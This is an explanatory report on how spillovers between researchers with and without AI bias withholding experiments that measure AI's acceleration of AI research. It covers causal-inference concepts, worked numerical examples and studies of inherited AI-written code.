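# Spillovers between researchers with and without AI in AI withholding experiments

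## What is an AI withholding experiment, and what does it assume about colleagues?

An AI withholding experiment measures how much AI speeds up research by taking it away from some of the people who use it. In the simplest version, an AI company randomly picks some of its researchers to work without AI for a few weeks or months while the rest keep using it. The experimenters then compare the two groups' output, or the time each group needed for similar work. The people who lose AI are the withheld researchers, and those who keep it are the treated researchers. The term "treated" comes from medical trials, but here the treated group works as usual and the control group's routine changes.

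Access to AI is assigned by lot because people otherwise decide for themselves how much to use it. Comparing heavy users with light users would then mix up the effect of AI with whatever makes someone a heavy user, such as skill, seniority or the kind of project. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap in output reflects AI or chance. Choosing how to measure output is harder. Lines of code are easy to count, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that their relationship to research progress is uncertain. Time spent on a defined task is a cleaner measure, though much research isn't divided into such tasks.

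### Why people want the number, and why asking is not enough

People are interested in the number because of a possible feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes observers who disagree about whether today's use of AI in AI research means this loop has begun. The answer affects safety decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving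 its models at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI. A withholding experiment seems like a direct way to make such an estimate more certain.

An easier alternative is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported that AI made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Value can rise less than speed because people take on extra tasks that AI has made quick but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. But METR had reasons to doubt the size of both figures. In its early 2025 study, participants had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that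 result well, gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Surveys inside a lab have the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR still recommends surveys, which are inexpensive and easy for a company to run, as a complement to other evidence.

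The questions are also ambiguous, and an experiment has the same ambiguity. METR asked how long it would have taken a respondent to deliver last month's work "if you had not had access to AI", which leaves open whether the respondent's colleagues lose AI as well. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, equally skilled but without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement, and there the rest of the team presumably keeps its AI. Losing AI alone is very different from the whole team losing it for someone who builds all day on code written by colleagues' agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work, such as writing and running programs).

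### Two researchers, four outcomes

Statisticians handle this kind of question with potential outcomes, which are the results a person would get under each condition the experimenters might assign. Only one of these outcomes ever happens. In an invented example, a researcher named Ana finishes 12 experiments a month with AI and 8 without, so AI adds 4. Her colleague Ben finishes 9 with AI and 7 without, so AI adds 2. The average effect is 3 experiments a month.

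Nobody can observe Ana both with and without AI in the same month, so the experimenters toss a coin to decide whether she or Ben works without it. If Ana keeps AI, they compare her 12 with Ben's 7 and get a difference of 5. If Ben keeps it, they compare his 9 with her 8 and get 1. Both answers are wrong, but they are equally likely and average to 3, the true average effect. A large experiment works the same way, and the error due to chance shrinks as the number of researchers grows.

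The calculation takes for granted that Ana has only two potential outcomes. Now suppose that Ben uses AI to repair an evaluation script that Ana also runs. Her month then depends on his access as well as her own, and she has four:

| Experiments Ana finishes | Ben has AI | Ben has no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has AI | 12 | 11 |
| Ana has no AI | 8 | 6 |

Without AI, Ana's output is now 8 experiments if Ben still has AI and 6 if he does not. Having AI adds 4 experiments to her output in the first case and 5 in the second. The coin toss always takes AI from exactly one of them, so the experimenters can see the 8 but never the 6, which requires both to go without. They also never see the 12, her output on an ordinary day when both have AI. If *n* researchers might all affect one another, each has 2^*n* potential outcomes, which is more than a million per researcher in a group of twenty.

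Experimenters usually cut this down to two with the no-interference assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on which other people have AI. If *z* is the full list of who has AI and who does not, *z*ᵢ is researcher *i*'s own entry, and *Y*ᵢ(*z*) is that researcher's outcome, then the assumption is that *Y*ᵢ(*z*) = *Y*ᵢ(*z*′) for any two lists with *z*ᵢ = *z*′ᵢ. In the table, the two numbers in each row would have to be equal. The assumption also fails if the effect is harmful. If Ben's agents filled the queue for computing time and slowed Ana down, the numbers would differ in the other direction.

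The statistician David Cox set out this condition in *Planning of Experiments* (1958). In a 1980 comment in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Donald Rubin combined it with a second condition, that the treatment has no hidden versions, and named the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The first condition is reasonable for many trials, since one patient's blood-pressure pill doesn't affect the blood pressure of the patient in the next bed. (Vaccines are the standard exception.) It is a much stronger assumption in a research organization, where people build on each other's code and findings. Randomization makes the groups alike on average, but the condition can still fail because Ana and Ben can still work together. The experimenters could not detect this failure from the two group averages alone.

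### Spillover and contamination

Practitioners who run such studies report interference as a problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running a "human uplift study", a trial of how access to a language model affects human performance. The team had approached 53 people, found through published studies and then referrals. Two annotators independently coded each transcript, and the team drew nine methodological challenges from the codes, including interference. They also rated how specific each challenge is to language models, and put interference in the middle category, for problems that are known in other fields but whose standard remedies do not work well enough here. Another of the nine challenges, models that change during a study, can violate the other half of Rubin's assumption,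 because two treated researchers may then have received different treatments.

Paskov and colleagues divide interference into spillover and contamination. Spillover happens when AI influences someone indirectly, through conversation, shared strategies or collaboration. Ana, who has lost access to AI, would be affected by spillover if she followed the rules but ran the script that Ben's agent repaired. Contamination happens when someone in the control group uses forbidden AI directly, as Ana would if she opened a chatbot at home to get through a hard bug.

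Contamination is a failure of compliance, whereas spillover can happen even when everyone follows the rules. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably has no way to get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, similarly notes that control participants can turn to commercial AI tools "after hours". The remedy for contamination is to monitor what people use, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises experimenters to verify that the control group did not use AI. But a complete log showing that Ana never used a model all month would be no evidence against spillover, because a colleague with AI could still have repaired the script.

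Contamination and spillover also bias the result differently. Contamination gives part of the treatment to some researchers who are meant to work without AI, so if AI helps, the measured benefit is too small. Spillover can bias the result in either direction, since Ben's use of AI might speed Ana up or get in her way.

Paskov and colleagues found that longer, more realistic studies are more exposed to both problems, while short, tightly controlled ones protect the causal comparison but may not resemble real use. They single out settings where people naturally exchange information, such as labs and workplaces. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a fairly controlled study. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model), which left few chances to benefit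 from another participant's AI. An AI company wants to know about projects that last months and involve many people. On such a project, Ana has time to adopt Ben's tools, read his results and copy his methods, and her deadlines make a forbidden chatbot tempting.

The interviews are good evidence that practitioners worry about interference, but they reveal little about its size in an AI company. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, the studies they discussed were most often about biology, and the article doesn't estimate how much spillover or contamination shifted any result. Agent use has also grown. By OpenAI's account, its median researcher (ranked by agent use) still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. A researcher working without AI in that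 organization would have had far more agent-made work around them than anyone in a 2025 study, so the interviews may well understate the current problem.

### What AI companies have made public

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) is publicly known to have an ongoing withholding program, which would randomly assign some of its researchers to work without AI. A lab could be running one without announcing it.

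The labs publish a different kind of evidence. In September, OpenAI reported on agent use, code and experiments across its research organization, with no comparison group working without AI. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but the company noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025. A group without AI but drawing on the same computing power could have helped separate the two explanations. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks similar quantities and adds researchers' own views of their AI use.

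Anthropic has relied heavily on asking its staff, including a survey of 132 engineers and researchers about how they use Claude. It has also run a randomized trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. That trial was a one-off study of learning, and its results can't be used to calculate how much AI speeds up the company's research.

Outside the labs, METR has run trials with open-source developers in which AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. METR (2026) found that a growing number of developers were unwilling to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR's fixed-task pilot avoids that problem by giving everyone AI. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in roughly 4.4 hours. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares the two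 models and does not show how either group would have done without AI.

Standing programs are probably so hard to find partly because of their cost. METR points out that these trials may grow more expensive as AI improves, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing. METR has nevertheless floated an idea close to a withholding experiment. Its survey had asked people what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and METR suggests that a future version might actually take away their access for a month, with some probability. If a lab did this with its researchers, most colleagues of those who lost access would still be using AI.

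## Which effect should the experiment measure, and how far can spillovers distort it?

The effect of AI on Ana's output depends on which of her four outcomes are compared. She runs 12 experiments a month when she and Ben both have AI, 8 when only Ben has it, and 6 when neither does. The effect is therefore 4 experiments a month if only her access changes, and 6 if Ben's changes too. Experimenters need to decide which effect they want to measure before they pick a design, because a design can estimate one accurately and be far off for another.

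### Direct, spillover and total effects

Vaccine researchers have long had this problem, because a vaccine can also protect the neighbors of the people who take it. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran gave widely used definitions in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008). They considered separate groups of people, where one person's treatment could affect others in the same group but nobody outside it. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates their definitions in a compact notation that also works for a lab. Let Ȳ(*z*; *s*) be the average output of researchers whose own access is *z* (1 with AI, 0 without) when a share *s* of the lab has AI. Ana's only colleague is Ben, so for her *s* is 1 if he has AI and 0 if he doesn't.

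| Effect | Definition | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect at share *s* | Ȳ(1; *s*) − Ȳ(0; *s*) | 4 if Ben has AI, 5 if not |
| Spillover on researchers without AI when the share goes from 0 to 1 | Ȳ(0; 1) − Ȳ(0; 0) | 2 |
| Spillover on researchers with AI when the share goes from 0 to 1 | Ȳ(1; 1) − Ȳ(1; 0) | 1 |
| Total effect | Ȳ(1; 1) − Ȳ(0; 0) | 6 |

Hudgens and Halloran subtract in the opposite order, because a vaccine should lower infections, and they call a spillover an "indirect" effect. Their total effect can compare any two shares of people treated. Here, the total effect is always the change from a lab where no one has AI to the same lab where everyone does.

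The total effect splits into a direct effect and a spillover in two ways. If Ben gets AI first, his access adds 2 to Ana's output (the spillover), and her own access then adds 4 (the direct effect). If Ana gets it first, her access adds 5 and Ben's then adds 1. The total is 6 either way. A direct effect is therefore a good substitute for the total effect only when the matching spillover is small, and the definition of a direct effect doesn't guarantee that.

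### Which decision needs which effect

A manager choosing tools for one person needs the direct effect at the lab's current treated share. That person's colleagues will keep using AI whatever the manager decides, so the manager doesn't need a comparison with an AI-free lab.

A research director who wants to extend access to a few more people should also count how those people's AI use affects everyone else. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, define this average indirect effect as the total change that one person's access causes in all other people's outcomes, averaged over everyone whose access could change. They proved that if access is randomized independently for each person, the direct and indirect effects add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of access.

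A forecaster of AI progress needs the total effect, because the feedback loop that worries people runs through whole labs. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration by comparing the company with an earlier time when it had much less help from AI. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, treat the total effect, the contrast between everyone and no one having the treatment, as the primary quantity of interest in many network experiments. A lab considering shutting off its internal AI after a safety scare would also need something close to the total effect, though in the short run it would keep the code that AI had already written.

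Safety thresholds often leave this choice open. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human baseline has AI assistance. In a lab, these thresholds also have the same ambiguity as METR's survey question, because the baseline could be Ȳ(0; 0.9) or Ȳ(0; 0).

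### Two labs with the same direct effect

A simple model shows how far apart these quantities can be. Suppose a researcher's output is

*Y* = 100 + 40*z* + *cs*.

In an invented example, a researcher in a lab without AI produces 100 units, having AI adds 40, and colleagues' AI use adds *c* once all of them have it. *c* may be positive if colleagues build useful tools with AI, or negative if their agents crowd the queue for computing time. Hu and colleagues discuss a model of the same form, adapted from research on whether farmers buy insurance, in which a farmer's decision depends on whether that farmer attended a training session and on the share of the farmer's friends who did. In such a model, the average direct effect is the coefficient on a person's own treatment and the average indirect effect is the coefficient on the share, however the experimenters assign the treatment.

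Now suppose a lab withholds AI from a tenth of its researchers, so that *s* = 0.9.

| | *c* = 30 | *c* = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated researchers' output | 167 | 122 |
| Withheld researchers' output | 127 | 82 |
| Ratio in the experiment | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Output if everyone had AI | 170 | 120 |
| Output if no one had AI | 100 | 100 |
| True whole-lab ratio | 1.70 | 1.20 |

With helpful spillovers, the experimenters would report that AI raises output by 31% when it actually raises the lab's output by 70%. With harmful spillovers, they would report 49% when the actual figure is 20%. Spillovers can therefore bias the estimate down or up, and anyone comparing the two estimates in this example would wrongly conclude that AI raises output more in the lab with harmful spillovers.

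Almost all of the error comes from the withheld group. The treated researchers produce nearly what they would if everyone had AI (167 instead of 170 in one lab, and 122 instead of 120 in the other). The withheld researchers are supposed to represent a lab without AI, where output would be 100, but they produce 127 in the first lab and 82 in the second. Taking a ratio makes the error worse. The measured ratio is 1 + 40/(100 + *cs*) and the true ratio is 1 + (40 + *c*)/100, so a larger positive *c* lowers the measured ratio but raises the true one. Subtracting instead of dividing gives 40 in both labs, which is the correct direct effect but doesn't include *c*.

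Spillovers can make AI appear to benefit a lab that gets no benefit from it. If *c* = −40, treated researchers produce 104 and withheld researchers 64, a ratio of 1.63, but the lab would produce 100 per person whether everyone had AI or no one did. AI would only help researchers take output from one another. Such an extreme case would be surprising.

Experimenters cannot determine even the sign of *c* from their results. Suppose they observe the averages 167 and 127 and don't know what the lab would produce without AI. Those averages are consistent with a positive, zero or negative *c*. If *c* is 30, the baseline is 100 and the true ratio is 1.70. If *c* is 0, the baseline is 127 and the true ratio is 1.31. If *c* is −20, the baseline is 145, the average would be 165 if everyone had AI, and the true ratio is 1.14.

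A larger sample doesn't solve this. Basse and Airoldi (2017), in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*, let each person's outcome depend in any way on who else has the treatment. They proved that if an experiment always leaves some people treated and some untreated, no estimator of the difference between treating everyone and treating no one is unbiased, meaning that none is right on average for every possible set of outcomes. They also showed that when outcomes are bounded by some maximum *M*, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least *M*²/8 for some possible outcomes. That is a typical error of about 35% of the maximum, and it doesn't shrink as more people take part. Assigning AI by independent coin tosses barely helps, because a lab of twenty researchers would end up all with AI or all without it about once in 500,000 tries, and only those tries would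 be informative.

These are worst-case results, and experimenters can avoid them by making assumptions about how people affect each other. *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* describes conditions under which they can estimate the total effect without knowing who influences whom. The linear model is also such an assumption. An experimenter who trusted it could work out *c* by comparing groups with different treated shares, which is the idea behind two-stage designs. But Eckles and colleagues warn that the usual simplifying assumptions are often implausible. For instance, the assumption that only a person's immediate contacts matter can fail over time, because if Ben's work changes Ana's this week, Ana's may change someone else's next week.

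### What a small permanent withheld group measures

A lab might prefer to withhold AI permanently from very few people, since it would lose little output and the rest of the lab could work normally. If 2% of researchers go without AI and *c* = 30, the researchers with AI produce 169.4, almost exactly what they would if everyone had it. The researchers without AI produce 129.4, which is further from the AI-free figure of 100 than the 115 they would produce if half the lab went without.

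Such a group therefore measures what a researcher loses by being without AI in a lab full of it. Keeping the group going for years makes the estimate more precise, but the withheld researchers never get any closer to working in an AI-free lab. (A small pilot in a lab that had not yet adopted AI would have the opposite problem. It would get the baseline right and miss what treated researchers gain from one another. Frontier labs can no longer run one.)

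The trend over time could also mislead people. Suppose *c* grows from 10 to 50 over several years as the lab accumulates AI-built tools, while the benefit of a researcher's own access stays at 40. The ratio between the two groups falls from 1.36 to 1.27, so AI seems to matter less each year, even though the true whole-lab ratio rises from 1.50 to 1.90.

### When AI helps more if colleagues also have it

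So far a colleague's AI has helped or hurt everyone equally. It may instead help only people who have AI themselves, for example if colleagues share prompts and agent set-ups that are useless without a model. The model could then be

*Y* = 100 + 40*z* + 30*zs*.

With 90% of the lab treated, treated researchers again produce 167, and a lab where everyone has AI again produces 170. But the withheld researchers now produce 100, as they would in an AI-free lab. The experimenters would find a ratio of 1.67, close to the true 1.70. The spillovers are as large as in the first lab, but they barely bias the estimate because none of them reach the withheld group. The bias therefore depends on who receives the spillovers as well as how big they are.

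The direct effect also now depends on the share of the lab that has AI. It is 40 + 30*s*, which comes to 43 in a pilot that gives AI to a tenth of the lab and 67 when nine tenths have it. Two teams could run these experiments in the same lab without making a mistake, and one estimate would still be more than 50% higher than the other. For the director who is considering a slight expansion at *s* = 0.9, the relevant figure is about 94, because one more researcher with AI gains 67 and that person's access adds about 27 in total to the output of colleagues who already have it.

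By contrast, Ana gains 5 experiments from AI if Ben doesn't have it, but only 4 if he does. Perhaps Ben's repaired script saves her a task she would otherwise give to her own agent. Where AI users can substitute for one another like this, a withholding experiment measures a smaller direct effect in a lab where AI is widespread than it would have in an early pilot.

### What an ordinary comparison still estimates

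Most experimenters compare group averages as if no participant affected any other. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2021), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, worked out what this comparison estimates when participants do affect each other and nobody knows how. They call the quantity the expected average treatment effect, or EATE. To construct it, take one possible list of who has AI. For each researcher, change only that person's access, leave the rest of the list alone and note the change in that person's output. Average these changes over all researchers, and then average again over every list that the randomization could produce. In symbols,

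EATE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ E[*Y*ᵢ(1; *Z*₋ᵢ) − *Y*ᵢ(0; *Z*₋ᵢ)],

where *Z*₋ᵢ is the random list of everyone else's access. The EATE is a direct effect, averaged over the conditions of the experiment that actually took place. It is 40 in both of the labs in the table, and Sävje and colleagues state plainly that it is not the difference between treating everyone and treating no one.

They proved that the ordinary comparison gets arbitrarily close to the EATE as the sample grows, provided that interference stays limited. They measure interference by counting, for each researcher, how many researchers have output that depends on the access of at least one person who also affects that researcher's output in this way. Each researcher is included in their own count. If access is assigned by independent coin tosses, the error shrinks at least as fast as √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the average count and *n* is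 the number of researchers in the sample. With no interference, *d* is 1 and the rate is the usual 1/√*n*. The average count may grow with the sample, but it must grow more slowly than *n*.

A research lab could easily break that condition. If one researcher's AI use changes a tool that the whole lab runs, everybody's output depends on that researcher's access, so *d* equals *n*. If the improved tool helps AI users more than others, the measured gap would depend heavily on whether that one researcher was randomly assigned AI. But the condition guards against the worst case, and a comparison can work without it. In the linear model everyone affects everyone, but each person's influence is tiny and reaches both groups equally, so the comparison still settles at 40.

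The method of randomization also matters. Suppose the experimenters pair Ana with Ben because they do similar work, and take AI from one of them at random. Ana finishes 11 experiments when she has AI and Ben doesn't, and 8 when Ben has it and she doesn't. The difference of 3 is half of her total effect and smaller than either of her direct effects. Sävje and colleagues therefore advise against pairing people who may affect each other. Hu and colleagues raise the same objection to Hudgens and Halloran's original definition of the direct effect. Under this design, that definition would give Ana a direct effect of 3, because it mixes a change in her access with a change in Ben's. The distortion is much smaller in bigger groups. If exactly 18 of 20 researchers keep AI and *c* = 30, the comparison gives 38.4 on average instead of 40.

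Even when the estimate is sound, the usual margin of error may be too narrow. Suppose experimenters estimate a gain of 40 with a standard error of 8, for a 95% interval of about 24 to 56. Sävje and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimated variance by a measure of interference, such as *d*. If *d* is 9, the standard error triples and the interval becomes −7 to 87. The correction is enough only if researchers contribute about equally to the uncertainty. The normal approximation behind the interval may also fail when some people are connected to very many others.

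The EATE also depends on the experiment's design, so a different treated share could give a different answer. Sävje and colleagues put a limit on how much it can change between similar designs when interference is sparse. In the lab where AI helps only AI users, reducing the treated share from 90% to 85% lowers the direct effect only from 67 to 65.5, but the effect would be close to 40 if hardly anyone had AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that each study specify the population, task, organizational context and AI implementation to which its findings apply. A withholding experiment should also state the treated share.

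## How does AI reach a withheld researcher through shared code and infrastructure?

Researchers in a lab usually run experiments with a training script that one colleague wrote and data that another cleaned, then score the results with tests that the whole lab uses. If AI helped make these, a withheld researcher gets some of AI's benefit, and some of its mistakes, just by doing their usual work. This is part of the spillover *c*.

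### From Ben's agent to Ana's next experiment

Suppose Ben's training runs keep stalling because the processors finish one batch of examples before the next arrives from storage. He asks a coding agent to rewrite the data loader, the program that fetches and prepares the batches. After the new version passes the lab's automatic tests and a colleague approves it, Ben merges it into the shared codebase. The next morning Ana, who has lost access to AI, downloads the latest code, as she does every day. Her runs used to take ten hours, including four hours of waiting for data. They now take eight hours because the wait has dropped to two.

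If machine time is what limits her, Ana can complete 20 runs in 160 hours instead of 16. So can Ben. Experimenters who counted runs would see 20 for each of them and no sign of the loader, even though AI had raised both totals by a quarter. (How much of that quarter AI deserves is a further question. If an engineer would have written the same loader by hand two months later, AI only brought the gain forward by two months.)

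An evaluation harness, which runs a model through a set of tests and records the scores, can help Ana more than Ben. She might spend a week writing her own scoring code, while Ben's agent could produce something usable in an afternoon. If a colleague's agent has already built a harness for everybody, Ana saves a week and Ben saves only an afternoon, so the gap between them shrinks. Comparing the two then misses the benefit to the whole lab and also gives a smaller estimate of the benefit from a researcher's own access.

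A harmful change can spread the same way. Suppose Ben's agent overlooks the lab's function for removing duplicate documents from a dataset and writes a second one, which handles capital letters slightly differently. Some scripts now call the old function and some call the new one. Ana edits the old one to test an idea about data quality, sees no effect, and loses two days before she discovers that her script calls the new one. Ben can't help her much, because he read only the agent's summary of the change, not the code. If he had the same problem, his agent might find both functions within an hour.

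The duplicate function therefore takes up about 16 of Ana's working hours and one of Ben's, which inflates both the difference and the ratio between them. Part of AI's measured benefit would then come from fixing problems that AI caused.

### Why switching AI off does not bring back the old lab

AI gives a lab a flow of new help each day, such as code, answers and bug fixes, which an administrator can stop by closing accounts. Earlier help leaves behind a stock of tools, tests, documentation and cleaned datasets, along with any duplicate functions, and this remains after the accounts close. When an experiment withholds AI from Ana, she loses only her own part of the flow. Her colleagues keep using AI to add to the stock, which she uses every day.

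Taking AI away from everyone would stop the whole flow, but the lab still wouldn't match one that never had AI. In the invented lab where *c* = 30, suppose that all 30 units come from AI-built tools, and that these tools lose 5% of their remaining value each month as they break or go out of date. If the lab shuts off AI for everyone, output per researcher falls from 170 as follows.

| Time since the shutdown | Value of remaining AI-built tools | Output per researcher | Apparent effect of AI (170 ÷ output) |
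|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 30 | 130 | 1.31 |
| 3 months | 25.7 | 125.7 | 1.35 |
| 1 year | 16.2 | 116.2 | 1.46 |
| 3 years | 4.7 | 104.7 | 1.62 |
| Lab that never had AI | 0 | 100 | 1.70 |

On the first day, the shutdown gives the same estimate, 1.31, as an experiment that withholds AI from a tenth of the lab. The estimate approaches the true figure only as the tools decay, and few labs would accept a three-year shutdown to get a more accurate one. Real tools would decay at very different rates. A cleaned dataset might stay useful for years, while a script written for one model design could be worthless within weeks.

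Harmful code in the stock may last longer than useful code, since people hesitate to delete code they don't understand. If the harm outweighed the benefit, a lab that switched AI off would produce less than one that never had it, and measuring AI's effect by shutting it off would overstate that effect.

A lab without AI would also have developed differently. It might have hired more engineers to build tools by hand, or kept its codebase small enough for people to read. Deleting every AI-written file would mostly leave programs that don't run, rather than recreate that lab. Freezing the withheld group's code would keep out later changes but leave in the AI-written code already there.

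### How much of a lab's code does AI write?

Published figures suggest that the stock of AI-written code is now large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, became available in February 2025. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, citing Anthropic's amended filing for a stock market listing. That article is machine-written, but TechSpot also reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer put the share at "90%-plus".

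According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025. Engineers review what it writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the figure at 75% on April 22, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The evidence on OpenAI's code is more anecdotal. Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had stopped writing code altogether by January.

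Such percentages depend on which teams and which code they count. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, he added that this was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average for merged lines was closer to 50% at the time.

All these percentages describe new code, but the same Anthropic filing also allows a guess at AI's share of the whole codebase. 金融界 reports from the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer contributes as much code in three months as in eleven years at the 2024 pace. Unless most of the new code is soon deleted or replaced, AI must already have written most of the codebase.

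That still doesn't show how much Ana depends on AI-written code. Her experiments may run mostly on a few old, hand-written files, and much of the new code may be tests or small tools for other teams. A lab could measure her dependence better by recording which lines her runs execute and looking up who or what wrote them.

### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

Ana runs a lot of AI-written code, but that doesn't show whether it helps her. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to testing this. One group of developers extended a program with or without AI. Other developers, who like Ana had no AI, then continued the work, and the experiment compared those who took over from someone who had used AI with those who took over from someone who hadn't.

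The program was a small Java web application for finding recipes. Of 449 people who signed up, 151 completed a task, and 95% of those were professional developers. In the first phase, people who liked working with AI used it to add a feature, while others added the same feature by hand. This produced 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend the recipe search further. Forty built on AI-assisted code and 35 on unassisted code.

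AI seemed to help the first group a great deal. Their median completion time was 30.7% shorter than that of the developers without AI, and the estimated speed-up for habitual AI users was 55.9%. But Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between the developers who took over:

| Outcome in the second phase | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) | Effect size | *p* |
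|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to 38) | δ = −0.079 | 0.56 |
| Mean code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.12) | *d* = 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to 1) | δ = 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to 0.10) | *d* = −0.21 | 0.37 |

The quality score falls when a program detects patterns that make code hard to follow, and test coverage is the share of lines that the automatic tests run. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations. Cliff's δ compares every member of one group with every member of the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's member has the higher value, minus the share in which that member has the lower value. A δ of −0.079 for time means that the first group's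 member had the higher time almost as often as the lower one.

These results don't show that the code made no difference. The interval for completion time runs from about half as long to about a fifth longer, so the results are consistent with a large helpful spillover or a moderate harmful one. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.5) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one (*d* = 0.2). Their timing data were also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of them estimated their working time afterward.

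A separate Bayesian analysis, which adjusted for the first developer's Java skill and AI habits, found a small quality gain of 0.10 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) when a habitual AI user had written the first version with AI. It also estimated a time saving of 12.6%, but the interval ran from 46% faster to 33% slower. With a more pessimistic starting assumption, the probability of any time saving dropped from 76% to below 40%.

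Borg and colleagues randomized who inherited which code, but not who wrote it with AI. The AI group was made up of people who preferred using it, and it included more Java beginners than the other group. The second phase therefore compares code written with AI by people who preferred using it with code written by hand by other people. Random assignment in the first phase would have separated the effect of the tool from differences between the groups, though more people might then have broken the rules.

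For a lab, an even bigger limitation is that every inheritor started from a finished feature. In the loader example, Ana gained because Ben's agent built something the lab might otherwise have had later or not at all. *Echoes of AI* holds that benefit fixed by design and tests only whether AI-assisted code is easier or harder to continue than hand-written code that does the same job. Researchers also run shared tools far more often than they rewrite them, so Ana could benefit from a loader that she would find hard to edit.

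The experiment is also small and old compared with work in a lab today. It ended in January 2025, before most developers had agents that could carry out whole tasks, and it followed a single handover in a program of about 2,500 lines. One participant, who used AI as heavily as possible, hinted at what was coming. This person added 10,788 lines for the first task, compared with a median of 166 for developers without AI. About 90% of those lines were comments, test code and a large styling library. The code's quality score was among the highest in the study, so each file may have been easy to read, but there was far more to look through.

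Later work with agents is less reassuring. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed working functions from real software projects and had agents write replacements that passed the same tests. They then asked an agent to solve a follow-on problem, starting from either the agent's code or the original human code. Across four models and four sets of problems, success rates were lower on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the losses better than the usual complexity measures, which mostly failed to explain them.

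All the developers in Patel and colleagues' study were agents, so its result is more direct evidence about treated researchers, whose agents build on other agents' code, than about Ana. If the harm fell mainly on treated researchers, it would narrow the measured gap.

### What happens to projects that adopt AI coding tools

Studies of open-source repositories (projects with a public record of every code change) can follow code for longer than an experiment can. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the other repositories from the change in the adopting ones over the same months. The result is the effect of adoption if both groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

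Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed had vanished after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high. A duplicate function like the one in Ana's lab is a possible problem, but copied code didn't increase significantly in this study.

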